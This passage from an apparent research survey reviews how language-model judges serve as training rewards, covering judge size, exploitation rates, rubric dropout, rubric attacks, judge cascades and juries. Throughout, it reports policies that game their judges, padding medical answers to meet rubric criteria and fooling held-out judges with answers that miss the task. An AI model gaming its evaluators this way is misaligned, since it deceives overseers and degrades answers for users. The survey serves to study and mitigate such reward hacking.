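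PPDPP's planner chooses a strategy, such as proposing a counter-price, and a frozen language model turns it into an utterance. Deng and colleagues tested PPDPP on haggling over second-hand goods, emotional support and teaching Italian. Planners as recent as *UP-NRPA* (2026) are still tested on the first two tasks.

The judge, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, answers a narrower question than SOTOPIA's. In a negotiation, it decides whether the two sides have reached a deal and, if so, extracts the price. The prompt includes an example in which the seller offers a price that the buyer hasn't yet accepted, which doesn't count as a deal. A formula then gives the reward:

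reward = (deal price − list price) / (buyer's target − list price)

For a bicycle listed at $200, a buyer with a target of $150 gets a reward of 1.1 for paying $145 and 0.7 for paying $165. Being charming doesn't increase the reward unless it lowers the price. Each turn that ends without a deal reduces the reward by 0.1, to discourage long conversations.

For emotional support, the judge chooses one of four answers: the patient feels worse (−1), feels the same (−0.5), feels better (0.5), or has had the problem solved (1). Deng and colleagues sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1.1 and averaged their values. If all ten are "feels better", the average is exactly 0.5. That is a success under the rule in the main text, where the score must be at least 0.5, but not under the rule in the appendix, where it must be above 0.5.

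Averaging ten samples gave finer rewards and better training than using one. In negotiations, the average score on the price formula, with failed deals counted as zero, was 0.23 before reinforcement learning. It rose to 0.26 with a reward based on one sample and to 0.34 with ten. In the Italian lessons, training with one sample did not raise the success rate, but training with ten raised it from 79.6% to 84.1%, or five more of the 113 test exercises.

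To check the judge, Deng and colleagues compared its labels with human labels on 50 dialogues from each task. They report F1 scores of 97.3 for negotiation, 93.4 for emotional support and 94.6 for Italian lessons, although another table gives 93.7 for negotiation with the same settings. The open models Llama-2 and Vicuna scored above 90 on negotiation but only 71 and 74 on the Italian lessons.

These scores support using GPT-3.5 for narrow questions like these, but not for scoring seven broad dimensions. They measure whether the judge recognised a deal, not how often it extracted the wrong price. The researchers made the comparison before their main tests, and it may not cover the kinds of dialogue the trained planner produces.

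PPDPP reports deals and prices separately, which reveals a trade-off that a single average would hide. Reinforcement learning cut the number of deals from 125 to 115 out of 188, but the deals reached were better for the buyer. In the bicycle example, the average price would fall from about $183 to $172.

Three annotators also compared PPDPP's replies with those of other systems. One of these was ProCoT, which prompts a language model to analyse the conversation and choose a strategy. The annotators preferred PPDPP to ProCoT by 30% to 11% for emotional support and 27% to 21% for negotiation, with the rest tied. They didn't compare PPDPP with the same planner before reinforcement learning, so their ratings can't show how much of the gain that GPT-3.5 measured would have been noticeable to people.

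## Weak and strong judges compared as training rewards

Unlike Li and colleagues' experiment, several studies from 2026 repeat the same training with a different judge, then test all the resulting policies in the same way. These policies write medical advice, scientific explanations, stories or solutions to maths problems rather than dialogue.

### The same training with two judges

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 scientific ones. Each question came with its own checklist of weighted criteria. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same.

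The researchers chose these judges by comparing several models' verdicts with the majority vote of their held-out panel of three frontier models. In the table, a false credit is a criterion that the judge marks as met but the panel doesn't.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | False credits, medicine | Agreement, science | False credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
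| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 7.7% | 84.8% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

Parameter count was a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel almost as often as the 120B version, while about a third of Qwen3-30B-A3B's verdicts were false credits.

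The gap between the two training judges looked smaller when measured against human experts' verdicts. GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper judge, had a macro F1 of 0.763 in medicine and 0.745 in science, four to six points below GPT-OSS-120B's score of about 0.80. Even so, training with the two judges produced very different policies.

### The exploitation rate

As training proceeds, the training judge gives the policy credit for criteria that it used to fail. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits that the whole held-out panel rejects:

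exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

Here w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't 25 training steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the bicycle buyer newly earns credit for paying $150 or less (5 points), giving a reason with each offer (3 points) and staying polite (2 points). If the panel finds that some offers came without a reason but accepts the other two credits, the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%.

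| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

These figures are conservative, because a credit that only two panel members reject doesn't count as false. But the starting level probably includes many ordinary mistakes unrelated to training, so the rise is more informative than the level.

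The rate can rise because false credits become more frequent or because genuine improvements stop. The panel's scores suggest that improvements did stop under GPT-4o-mini. In medicine, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising, so later training mostly taught the policy to score well with that judge.

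Larger policies had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave these policies higher scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

### What the weaker judge cost

HealthBench is a separate measure of the two medical runs, since physicians wrote its criteria and GPT-4.1 applied them. The table shows the scores on the same 1,000 conversations.

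| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

For the first 50 steps, the choice of judge made no difference. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports 25%, but its published scores give 19%.) The other policy improved until step 350 and then kept nearly all of its gain.

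The policy trained with the weaker judge gained 0.078 at its peak, about three quarters of the 0.105 peak gain with the stronger judge. Stopping at that peak would have kept most of the benefit, but a team couldn't have found it from GPT-4o-mini's scores, which were highest at or near the end of training. Each setting had only one run, so a repeat might peak at a different step.

### Three kinds of grading error

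Across the four runs, the training judges gave 53,447 false credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 compared the training judge's explanation with the panel's and wrote one sentence on why the false credit occurred. These descriptions fell into three groups, which the table illustrates with the bicycle negotiation.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The buyer must give a reason with every offer but gives one only with the first |
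| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The buyer must propose a collection time, and the judge accepts "I live nearby" |
| Accepting something merely related | 29.4% | The buyer must mention the worn chain, and the judge accepts a remark about the bicycle's age |

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, and those proportions barely changed during training. The policies apparently produced more answers of the kinds that the judges already overrated, rather than answers that caused a new kind of error.

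Better grading instructions might reduce these errors, but the existing ones already told the judges to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing. The grouping of the errors is less certain than the counts, because language models both described and sorted them.

### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Calculating the exploitation rate takes many calls to expensive models. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning signal that needs no judge, which they call the *self-internalization gap*. It measures how differently the policy answers when it can see the rubric.

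At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the policy would find the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average of [log p(answer without rubric) − log p(answer with rubric)]

The average is per token, so long answers don't count more than short ones. If a typical token has a probability of 0.6 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.5, the gap shrinks to −0.18. The policy without the rubric now writes more like it does when given the rubric.

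That version is a useful target because the panel already rates it highly. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when given the medical rubrics, about twice the best score that a model trained with GPT-4o-mini reached without them.

Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the gap stopped improving partway through training, while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising. The three medical policies would have lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score if training had stopped when the gap was closest to zero. They would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 points if it had stopped when GPT-4o-mini's scores peaked.

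However, the signal depends on the rubric being right. If the rubric has the wrong criteria, a policy can learn to meet them more fully while its answers get worse.

### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues found evidence of this problem in the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge. The three panel models compared the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

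The judges were the same in both comparisons, so a weaker grader can't explain the reversal. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy did worse.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
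| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good answer should mention, but they can't foresee every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

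Training changed the policy in line with the weights. The share of content criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Among answers to the same question, those that met more content criteria also tended to make more claims and more false ones. The *proportion* of false claims hardly changed with the content score, so the extra errors may have come from saying more. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't test whether rebalancing the weights would solve the problem.

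The preference for the untrained model also depends on the researchers' instructions for judging without the rubric, which weren't neutral about length. The researchers told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. No people compared the two sets of answers, and the policy had improved on the physicians' criteria in HealthBench. On HealthBench's questions, the overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24. Penalties carry 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics, although training didn't use them.

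A stronger judge still helped. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge instead of GPT-4o-mini, overall quality fell less than half as much in medicine and about a fifth as much in science.

### Larger judges and judges that reason

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate gpt-oss-120b as a judge, using about 164,000 answers that gpt-oss-120b had scored. Some of these judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned in writing first. The researchers then trained three policies, of 4 to 8 billion parameters, with the different judges and used gpt-oss-120b as the held-out judge.

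Larger non-reasoning judges generally delayed the reward hacking and raised the policy's peak score, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent the decline.

The reasoning judges learned in two stages. First they copied gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning along with its scores, a step called *distillation*. Then they practised scoring, with this reward:

reward = 1 − (judge's score − reference score)² / 81

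The divisor is the largest possible squared error on the scale, so a perfect match gets 1 and the worst possible score gets 0. The researchers also trained some judges without distillation and others distilled from shorter reasoning, to see which parts of the method mattered.

| Judge | Average length of reasoning | Alpha with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|---|
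| 14B, no reasoning | None | 0.878 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with gpt-oss-120b's rubrics | None | 0.897 | Similar decline |
| 4B, reasoning with distillation | Not reported | 0.859 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning with distillation | 982 tokens | 0.893 | Rose to a high level |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | Not reported | 0.851 | Similar decline |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | Not reported | 0.860 | Similar decline |
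| 8B, medium reasoning | 200 tokens | 0.860 | Lower on average than with long reasoning |
| 8B, short reasoning | 43 tokens | 0.799 | More severe decline than with medium reasoning |

Agreement on fixed answers predicted these results poorly, and the 14B non-reasoning judge was not the only example. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than 0.01 in alpha, but only training with the distilled one led to high scores.

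Reasoning at length took a lot of compute. In a full training run, the reasoning judge occupied 32 A100 processors for about 120 hours, or roughly 3,840 processor-hours. Training the judge beforehand took about ten hours on eight processors for each pass through its data.

### When a policy misleads the held-out judge too

Training with a reasoning judge, which costs more, produced policies that gpt-oss-120b scored higher. But Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one such policy, a Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge, and found that it had received high scores from both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 for answers that did not do the task.

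The comparison between judges therefore shows which judges trained policies that gpt-oss-120b scored highly, but not which trained better policies. A policy whose score fell may have been no worse than one whose score rose. Its faults may just have been easier for gpt-oss-120b to recognise.

The benefit of distillation has a similar alternative explanation. A judge that copies gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, and a policy that exploits those weaknesses will score well with both judges. Liu and colleagues' results fit this less favourable explanation as well as their own conclusion that an effective judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning.

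Copied reasoning can't be the whole cause, because the policy also scored well with GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 scored the policy at 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. That test used different prompts and compared answers in pairs, but it still didn't expose the problem. The policies based on the two Qwen models scored lower on it.

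A fall in a held-out judge's scores is therefore more informative than a rise, because a rise may come from a weakness it shares with the training judge.

Reading about 100 of the policy's answers was enough to reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues couldn't fix it by rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions, even after they knew what to look for.

### Whether reasoning helps depends on the reference

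Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about reasoning. Their policies wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge chose the better one, and training made that story more probable relative to the other. The judges were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The held-out reference was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes.

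At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference on fixed pairs of stories more often than the judges that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the direct judges reached higher peak ratings. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. Similarly, a 4B reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better-rated policy than a version from later in its own training with 82.3% accuracy.

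In both this study and Liu and colleagues', the judges that worked the same way as the reference appeared to train better policies. Liu and colleagues' reference reasons before scoring, and their reasoning judges did better. Raychev and colleagues' reference answers directly, as did their more successful judges. Raychev and colleagues say this resemblance may explain part of their result. The judges' training also differed, with the reasoning judges learning by reinforcement and the others by imitation.

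A small check with a different judge supports this caution. Qwen3-235B compared stories from the two kinds of policy and preferred those from policies trained with direct-answer judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. In one of the settings where a direct-answer judge had won, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with it began with the same line.

Judge size had a clearer effect. With a 4B policy, the 14B direct-answer judge produced the highest ratings of any size tested, so a judge larger than the policy can still be worth its cost. Among reasoning judges, the 8B model did slightly better than the 14B one.

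### A comparison with known answers

Maths problems don't need a held-out judge because a program can check the answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used this to measure how far policies exploit judges of different sizes. Each judge saw a school maths problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and its confidence that the solution was right served as the reward.

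The table shows the results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% of the test problems before this training. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct solutions.

| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted at the start | Wrong solutions accepted late in training | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
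| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to exploit. Size predicted this less reliably across families, since OLMo-2-7B ended up accepting almost twice as many wrong solutions as Qwen2.5-7B.

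Even the best judge only prevented harm. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy did not rise by more than four percentage points at any checkpoint. When Wang rewarded a 1.5B policy for correct answers, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so that policy could improve. The smaller policy made no detectable gain even when rewarded for correct answers, so the judges may not explain why it failed to improve.

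Wang also asked whether the judge's own accuracy matters more than its lead over the policy. In one planned comparison, a 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than a 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, yet the 0.5B policy exploited its judge about 3.5 times sooner. This suggests that the judge's own accuracy matters more, but 12 combinations were too few to separate the two explanations.

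Llama-3.2-3B, a judge held out from these runs, was little or no more likely to accept wrong solutions that exploited the weakest Qwen judge than to accept the policies' earlier mistakes. It was somewhat more likely to accept those that exploited the 3B and 7B judges. A stronger training judge may therefore leave fewer errors to exploit, but the ones that remain may be harder for another judge to catch.

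### How much a larger judge is worth

Researchers compared AI judges of different sizes before they trained policies with each one. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 at choosing between summaries. The largest agreed with human preferences 78.0% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%. These figures measure only agreement, and the advantage of larger judges is less consistent in training results.

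Two studies suggest that the benefit of a stronger judge levels off. *RANGER* (2026) trained an agent to find information in graphs, using judges from the company Mistral. The agent did much worse with an 8B judge than with a 24B one, but moving up to 128B helped only marginally. The smallest judge also gave the highest rewards. In *QUBRIC* (2026), policies trained with a 32B judge, a 235B judge and a commercial frontier model were of comparable quality. The commercial model rewarded longer responses, so more of its policy's answers reached the length limit.

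How researchers prompt a small judge can matter as much as its size. Zhang and colleagues trained two small policies with either a 3B or a 20B judge and tried several verdict formats. The table averages their published results over both policies and four tests, all graded by GPT-OSS-120B.

| Format | 3B judge | 20B judge | Tests in which the 20B judge did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, then true or false | 0.341 | 0.352 | 7 of 8 |
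| Explanation, then a rating from 0 to 10 | 0.344 | 0.363 | 8 of 8 |
| All criteria in one call | 0.329 | 0.348 | 8 of 8 |
| True or false only | 0.349 | 0.350 | 4 of 8 |
| True or false, then an explanation | 0.359 | 0.353 | 3 of 8, with one tie |

Training with the 3B judge produced slightly better policies than training with the 20B judge when both gave the verdict before the explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that explains first may make a mistake in the explanation and then reach the wrong verdict because of it. Asking for the verdict first prevents this and requires no extra computation. The differences are small, and some are within the variation between repeated runs, but they show that the result of comparing judge sizes can depend on the prompt.

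In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got better results from a small judge by replacing its written verdict with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion. They trained the probe on 500 answers labelled by GPT-4o, which cost about $2.43. They then trained the same 4B policy with different judges and had GPT-4o grade the results.

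| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers (macro F1) | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B model that writes verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Training with the 1.7B probe as the judge produced the best policy. The untrained policy scored 0.232. The 8B model, which wrote verdicts, used 10.7 times as much computing time for judging as the probe did. The whole run took only 1.26 times as long with the 8B model, because judging ran in parallel and the rest of the training took the same time.

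Agreement rose with probe size, but the policy's score peaked with the 1.7B probe. The larger probes more often gave near-maximum rewards to all of a policy's answers, which left GRPO with smaller reward differences to learn from.

The comparison with the 8B model favours the probe in that GPT-4o both supplied the probe's training labels and graded the final policies, while the 8B model wasn't trained on GPT-4o's labels. In a blind test, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy's answer to the untrained model's on 72 of 100 questions. They didn't compare the probe-trained policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the 8B model's scores.

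### From single answers to dialogue

Apart from *RANGER*'s search agent, the policies in these comparisons wrote single responses. The closest comparison for dialogue is *MICA*, the emotional-support study, in which switching the training judge hardly changed the final score. That fits the idea that the benefit of a stronger judge levels off among capable judges, but *MICA* tested only large ones, so it can't show how small a judge would have to be before it started to fail.

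The threshold may be higher for dialogue, where a judge has to follow both speakers over many turns. Xie and colleagues warn that their probe may need retraining and new tests before use on dialogue. Reasoning at length might help a judge more with dialogue than with story writing, but it would add to the compute needed to read a long transcript for every score.

Mahmoud and colleagues' two measurements would also need changes. The exploitation rate compares answers to the same question at successive checkpoints. In a negotiation, the buyer may meet a criterion at one checkpoint and fail it at the next because the seller behaved differently, so researchers would need several episodes per scenario to distinguish learning from chance variation. The self-internalization gap could use only the probabilities of the policy's own utterances, but nobody has tested whether it would still predict when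 to stop training.

The problem of incomplete rubrics is more likely to carry over, because no judge can penalise what the rubric leaves out. A partner might discourage some padding by losing patience, but that doesn't always happen. In SOTOPIA-RL, for example, utterances grew longer as the researchers added dimensions to the reward.

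## Ways to keep judging cheap and trustworthy

If a cheap judge's confidence shows which of its verdicts are likely to be wrong, a team needs an expensive judge only for the doubtful ones. Other methods combine several cheap judges, make the rubric harder to exploit, or use a small number of human labels to correct the judge's results.

### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) arranged judges in a *cascade*, from cheapest to most expensive. The first judge reads two responses and chooses the better one. If its confidence reaches a threshold, its choice stands; otherwise, the pair goes to the next judge. If the last judge also falls short of its threshold, the pair gets no verdict.

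The probability a model assigns to its own choice is a poor measure of confidence because it overstates how often people would agree. Jung and colleagues instead prompted each judge up to five times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and averaged the probabilities. For GPT-4, this cut the gap between confidence and agreement with people by more than half.

The team sets the thresholds using a calibration sample, typically 500 pairs that people have labelled. Suppose it will accept up to 15% disagreement with the human labels. At a strict threshold, the judge gives verdicts on 200 pairs, and 20 of them (10%) differ from the human labels. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as about 13%, which is within the limit. At a looser threshold, the judge gives verdicts on 300 pairs, and 39 of them (13%) differ. The true rate could then be as high as about 16%,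 so the team keeps the strict threshold.

This procedure guarantees that

P(judge agrees with people | judge gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the disagreement the team will accept. The guarantee can fail if the calibration sample is unlucky, and Jung and colleagues set the chance of that at 10%. The table shows their results on votes from Chatbot Arena. The main cascade used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo.

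| Judges | Target agreement | Actual agreement | Pairs decided | Cost relative to GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | None | 77.8% | 100% | 1 |
| Cascade, one prompt per judge | 80% | 80.2% | 77.6% | 0.22 |
| Cascade with Mixtral instead of GPT-4 | 80% | 80.3% | 68.3% | 0.13 |
| Cascade, one prompt per judge | 85% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 0.66 |
| Cascade, five prompts per judge | 85% | 85.8% | 63.2% | 2.85 |

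The costs cover only calls to OpenAI's models. With five prompts and a target of 85%, the cascade cost almost three times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. GPT-4, the most expensive judge, supplied only 17.5% of the verdicts, but it also judged every pair that was left undecided, so about 48% of all pairs reached it. Using one prompt instead of five made the cascade cheaper than asking GPT-4 about every pair and lowered coverage by only two points.

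The undecided pairs are not a random sample, since people also agreed with each other less often on them (82% of the time, compared with 90% on the decided pairs). Leaving cases out can bias a comparison if the judge abstains more often for better or worse systems, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*.

The guarantee may not hold during training. Jung and colleagues calibrated their thresholds on some chatbots' answers and tested them on other chatbots' answers, and the guarantee still held in more than 90% of runs. But those chatbots hadn't trained on the judges' scores. A policy trained on the cheap judge's scores may produce dialogues that this judge confidently overrates, and the cascade would never send these to the stronger judge. A team could reduce this risk by also sending the stronger judge a random share of the dialogues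 that the cheap judge scores confidently.

### Averaging several small judges

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, replaced GPT-4 as the judge with a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, the models voted on whether each answer was correct. On difficult Chatbot Arena prompts, the panel averaged the models' scores.

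| Measure of agreement with people | GPT-4 | Best single small judge | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Cohen's kappa | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA, Cohen's kappa | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA, Cohen's kappa | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| Chatbot Arena ranking, correlation | 0.817 | 0.883 | 0.917 |

The panel cost a seventh to an eighth as much as GPT-4 Turbo. On the factual questions, however, the best small judge alone had most of the panel's advantage over GPT-4. GPT-4's low score on Natural Questions was partly due to the prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725. These judges had a reference answer to compare with, which a judge of negotiations doesn't have.

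A panel improves on its members only to the extent that their errors differ. If k judges make errors of equal size, and each pair's errors correlate at ρ, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With no correlation, three judges count as three. With a correlation of 0.65, roughly what Kim and colleagues found when models rated résumés, three judges count as 1.3, and no number of judges could count as more than 1/ρ, or about 1.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for nine judges from seven model families on tests of everyday inference. The panel was worth 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

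One faulty judge can also distort a plain average. If two judges give the bicycle buyer a 5 and a third gives every buyer a 10, the average is 6.7 but the median is still 5. *RoPoLL* proves that one corrupted judge can bias a plain average without limit when scores are unbounded, and that a robust average can tolerate corruption in up to half the panel. Neither kind of average helps if most judges overrate the same charming buyer.

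### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

A policy can exploit a fixed checklist by finding an easy way to satisfy one criterion and repeating it everywhere. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this strategy less reliable by leaving a random share of the criteria out of the reward at each training step. All attempts at the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still grades the full checklist in one call, so the method needs no extra judging.

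Randomly leaving out criteria makes the training signal noisier for a trick that satisfies one criterion than for broad improvement. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation. For example, two bicycle episodes might both score 4 points above their group's average, one by gaining all 4 points on a single criterion and the other by gaining 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 2 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has a standard deviation of 1.

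They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the held-out judge. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter policy on separate test questions. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600. The training judge's late scores are calculated from the published gap between the two judges.

| Subject | Criteria left out | Training judge, late | Held-out judge, late | Held-out judge, peak |
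|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 68.5 | 28.2 | 31.2 |
| Medicine | About 30% | 67.9 | 29.2 | 30.9 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 68.5 | 30.1 | 31.5 |
| Science | None | 87.6 | 50.4 | 67.5 |
| Science | About 30% | 86.7 | 56.8 | 69.4 |
| Science | About 50% | 86.9 | 57.4 | 69.8 |

GPT-4o-mini's scores were almost the same with and without dropout, so a team relying on them would have seen no benefit. The held-out judge's scores showed that dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria left out, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping training at the peak would have helped more. In medicine, the run without dropout peaked at 31.2, higher than the late average of any dropout run.

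Leaving out 60% of the criteria lowered the late medical score to slightly below the ordinary run's. The best share to leave out also varied with the subject and the size of the policy, and each setting had only one run. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the attempts did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

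Dropout works less well when criteria are near-duplicates. If three criteria all reward politeness and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which raised the held-out scores further. Dropout can't make up for a missing criterion, such as one that penalizes inventing a sick child.

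### Attacking a rubric before training

A team can look for criteria missing from a rubric by having a model write answers that exploit it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests rubrics written by language models on questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One question asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the evidence includes no prevention trials. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100, while an honest answer explaining the problem scored 36.

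In each test, Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score highly. Claude Haiku 4.5 then uses the rubric to score this answer and an honest one. The rubric counts as exploited if Opus's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and a verifier finds that Opus's answer violates a prepared list of permitted and forbidden claims.

Across 150 questions, the exploitation rate ranged from 8% for rubrics written by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 questions chosen for difficulty, it ranged from 36% to 98%. None of the 45 rubrics based on the prepared lists was exploited, so a good rubric was possible for these questions. Warning the rubric writers about overconfident claims did not close the gap.

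These rates are best used to compare rubric writers, because they depend heavily on the verifier. Three versions of the verifier gave exploitation rates of 33%, 76% and 67% for the same 45 rubrics from one model, with the same attacking answers and scores.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such attacks to repair rubrics. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious fault, and a separate quality judge confirms the fault. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the faulty response now loses points and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. This repeats for up to seven rounds. For the bicycle checklist, an attack using the invented child might lead to a criterion that the buyer's claims must match its profile.

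In tests on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better, repaired rubrics gave the better response the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was 72.8% when the model wrote practice responses without trying to defeat the rubric, so the attempts to defeat it accounted for much of the gain. Training with the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings.

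Repair takes extra model calls for every rubric, but only once, before training. The method can't find a fault that its own quality judge misses. In the main experiments, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite served as the attacker, the quality judge and the repairer, so all three probably shared some blind spots.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

Human labels can correct a judge's overall result even when its individual verdicts remain unreliable. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use two error measures. *Sensitivity* is the share of good dialogues that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad ones that it fails. The measured pass rate combines the good dialogues it passes with the bad ones it should have failed:

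measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

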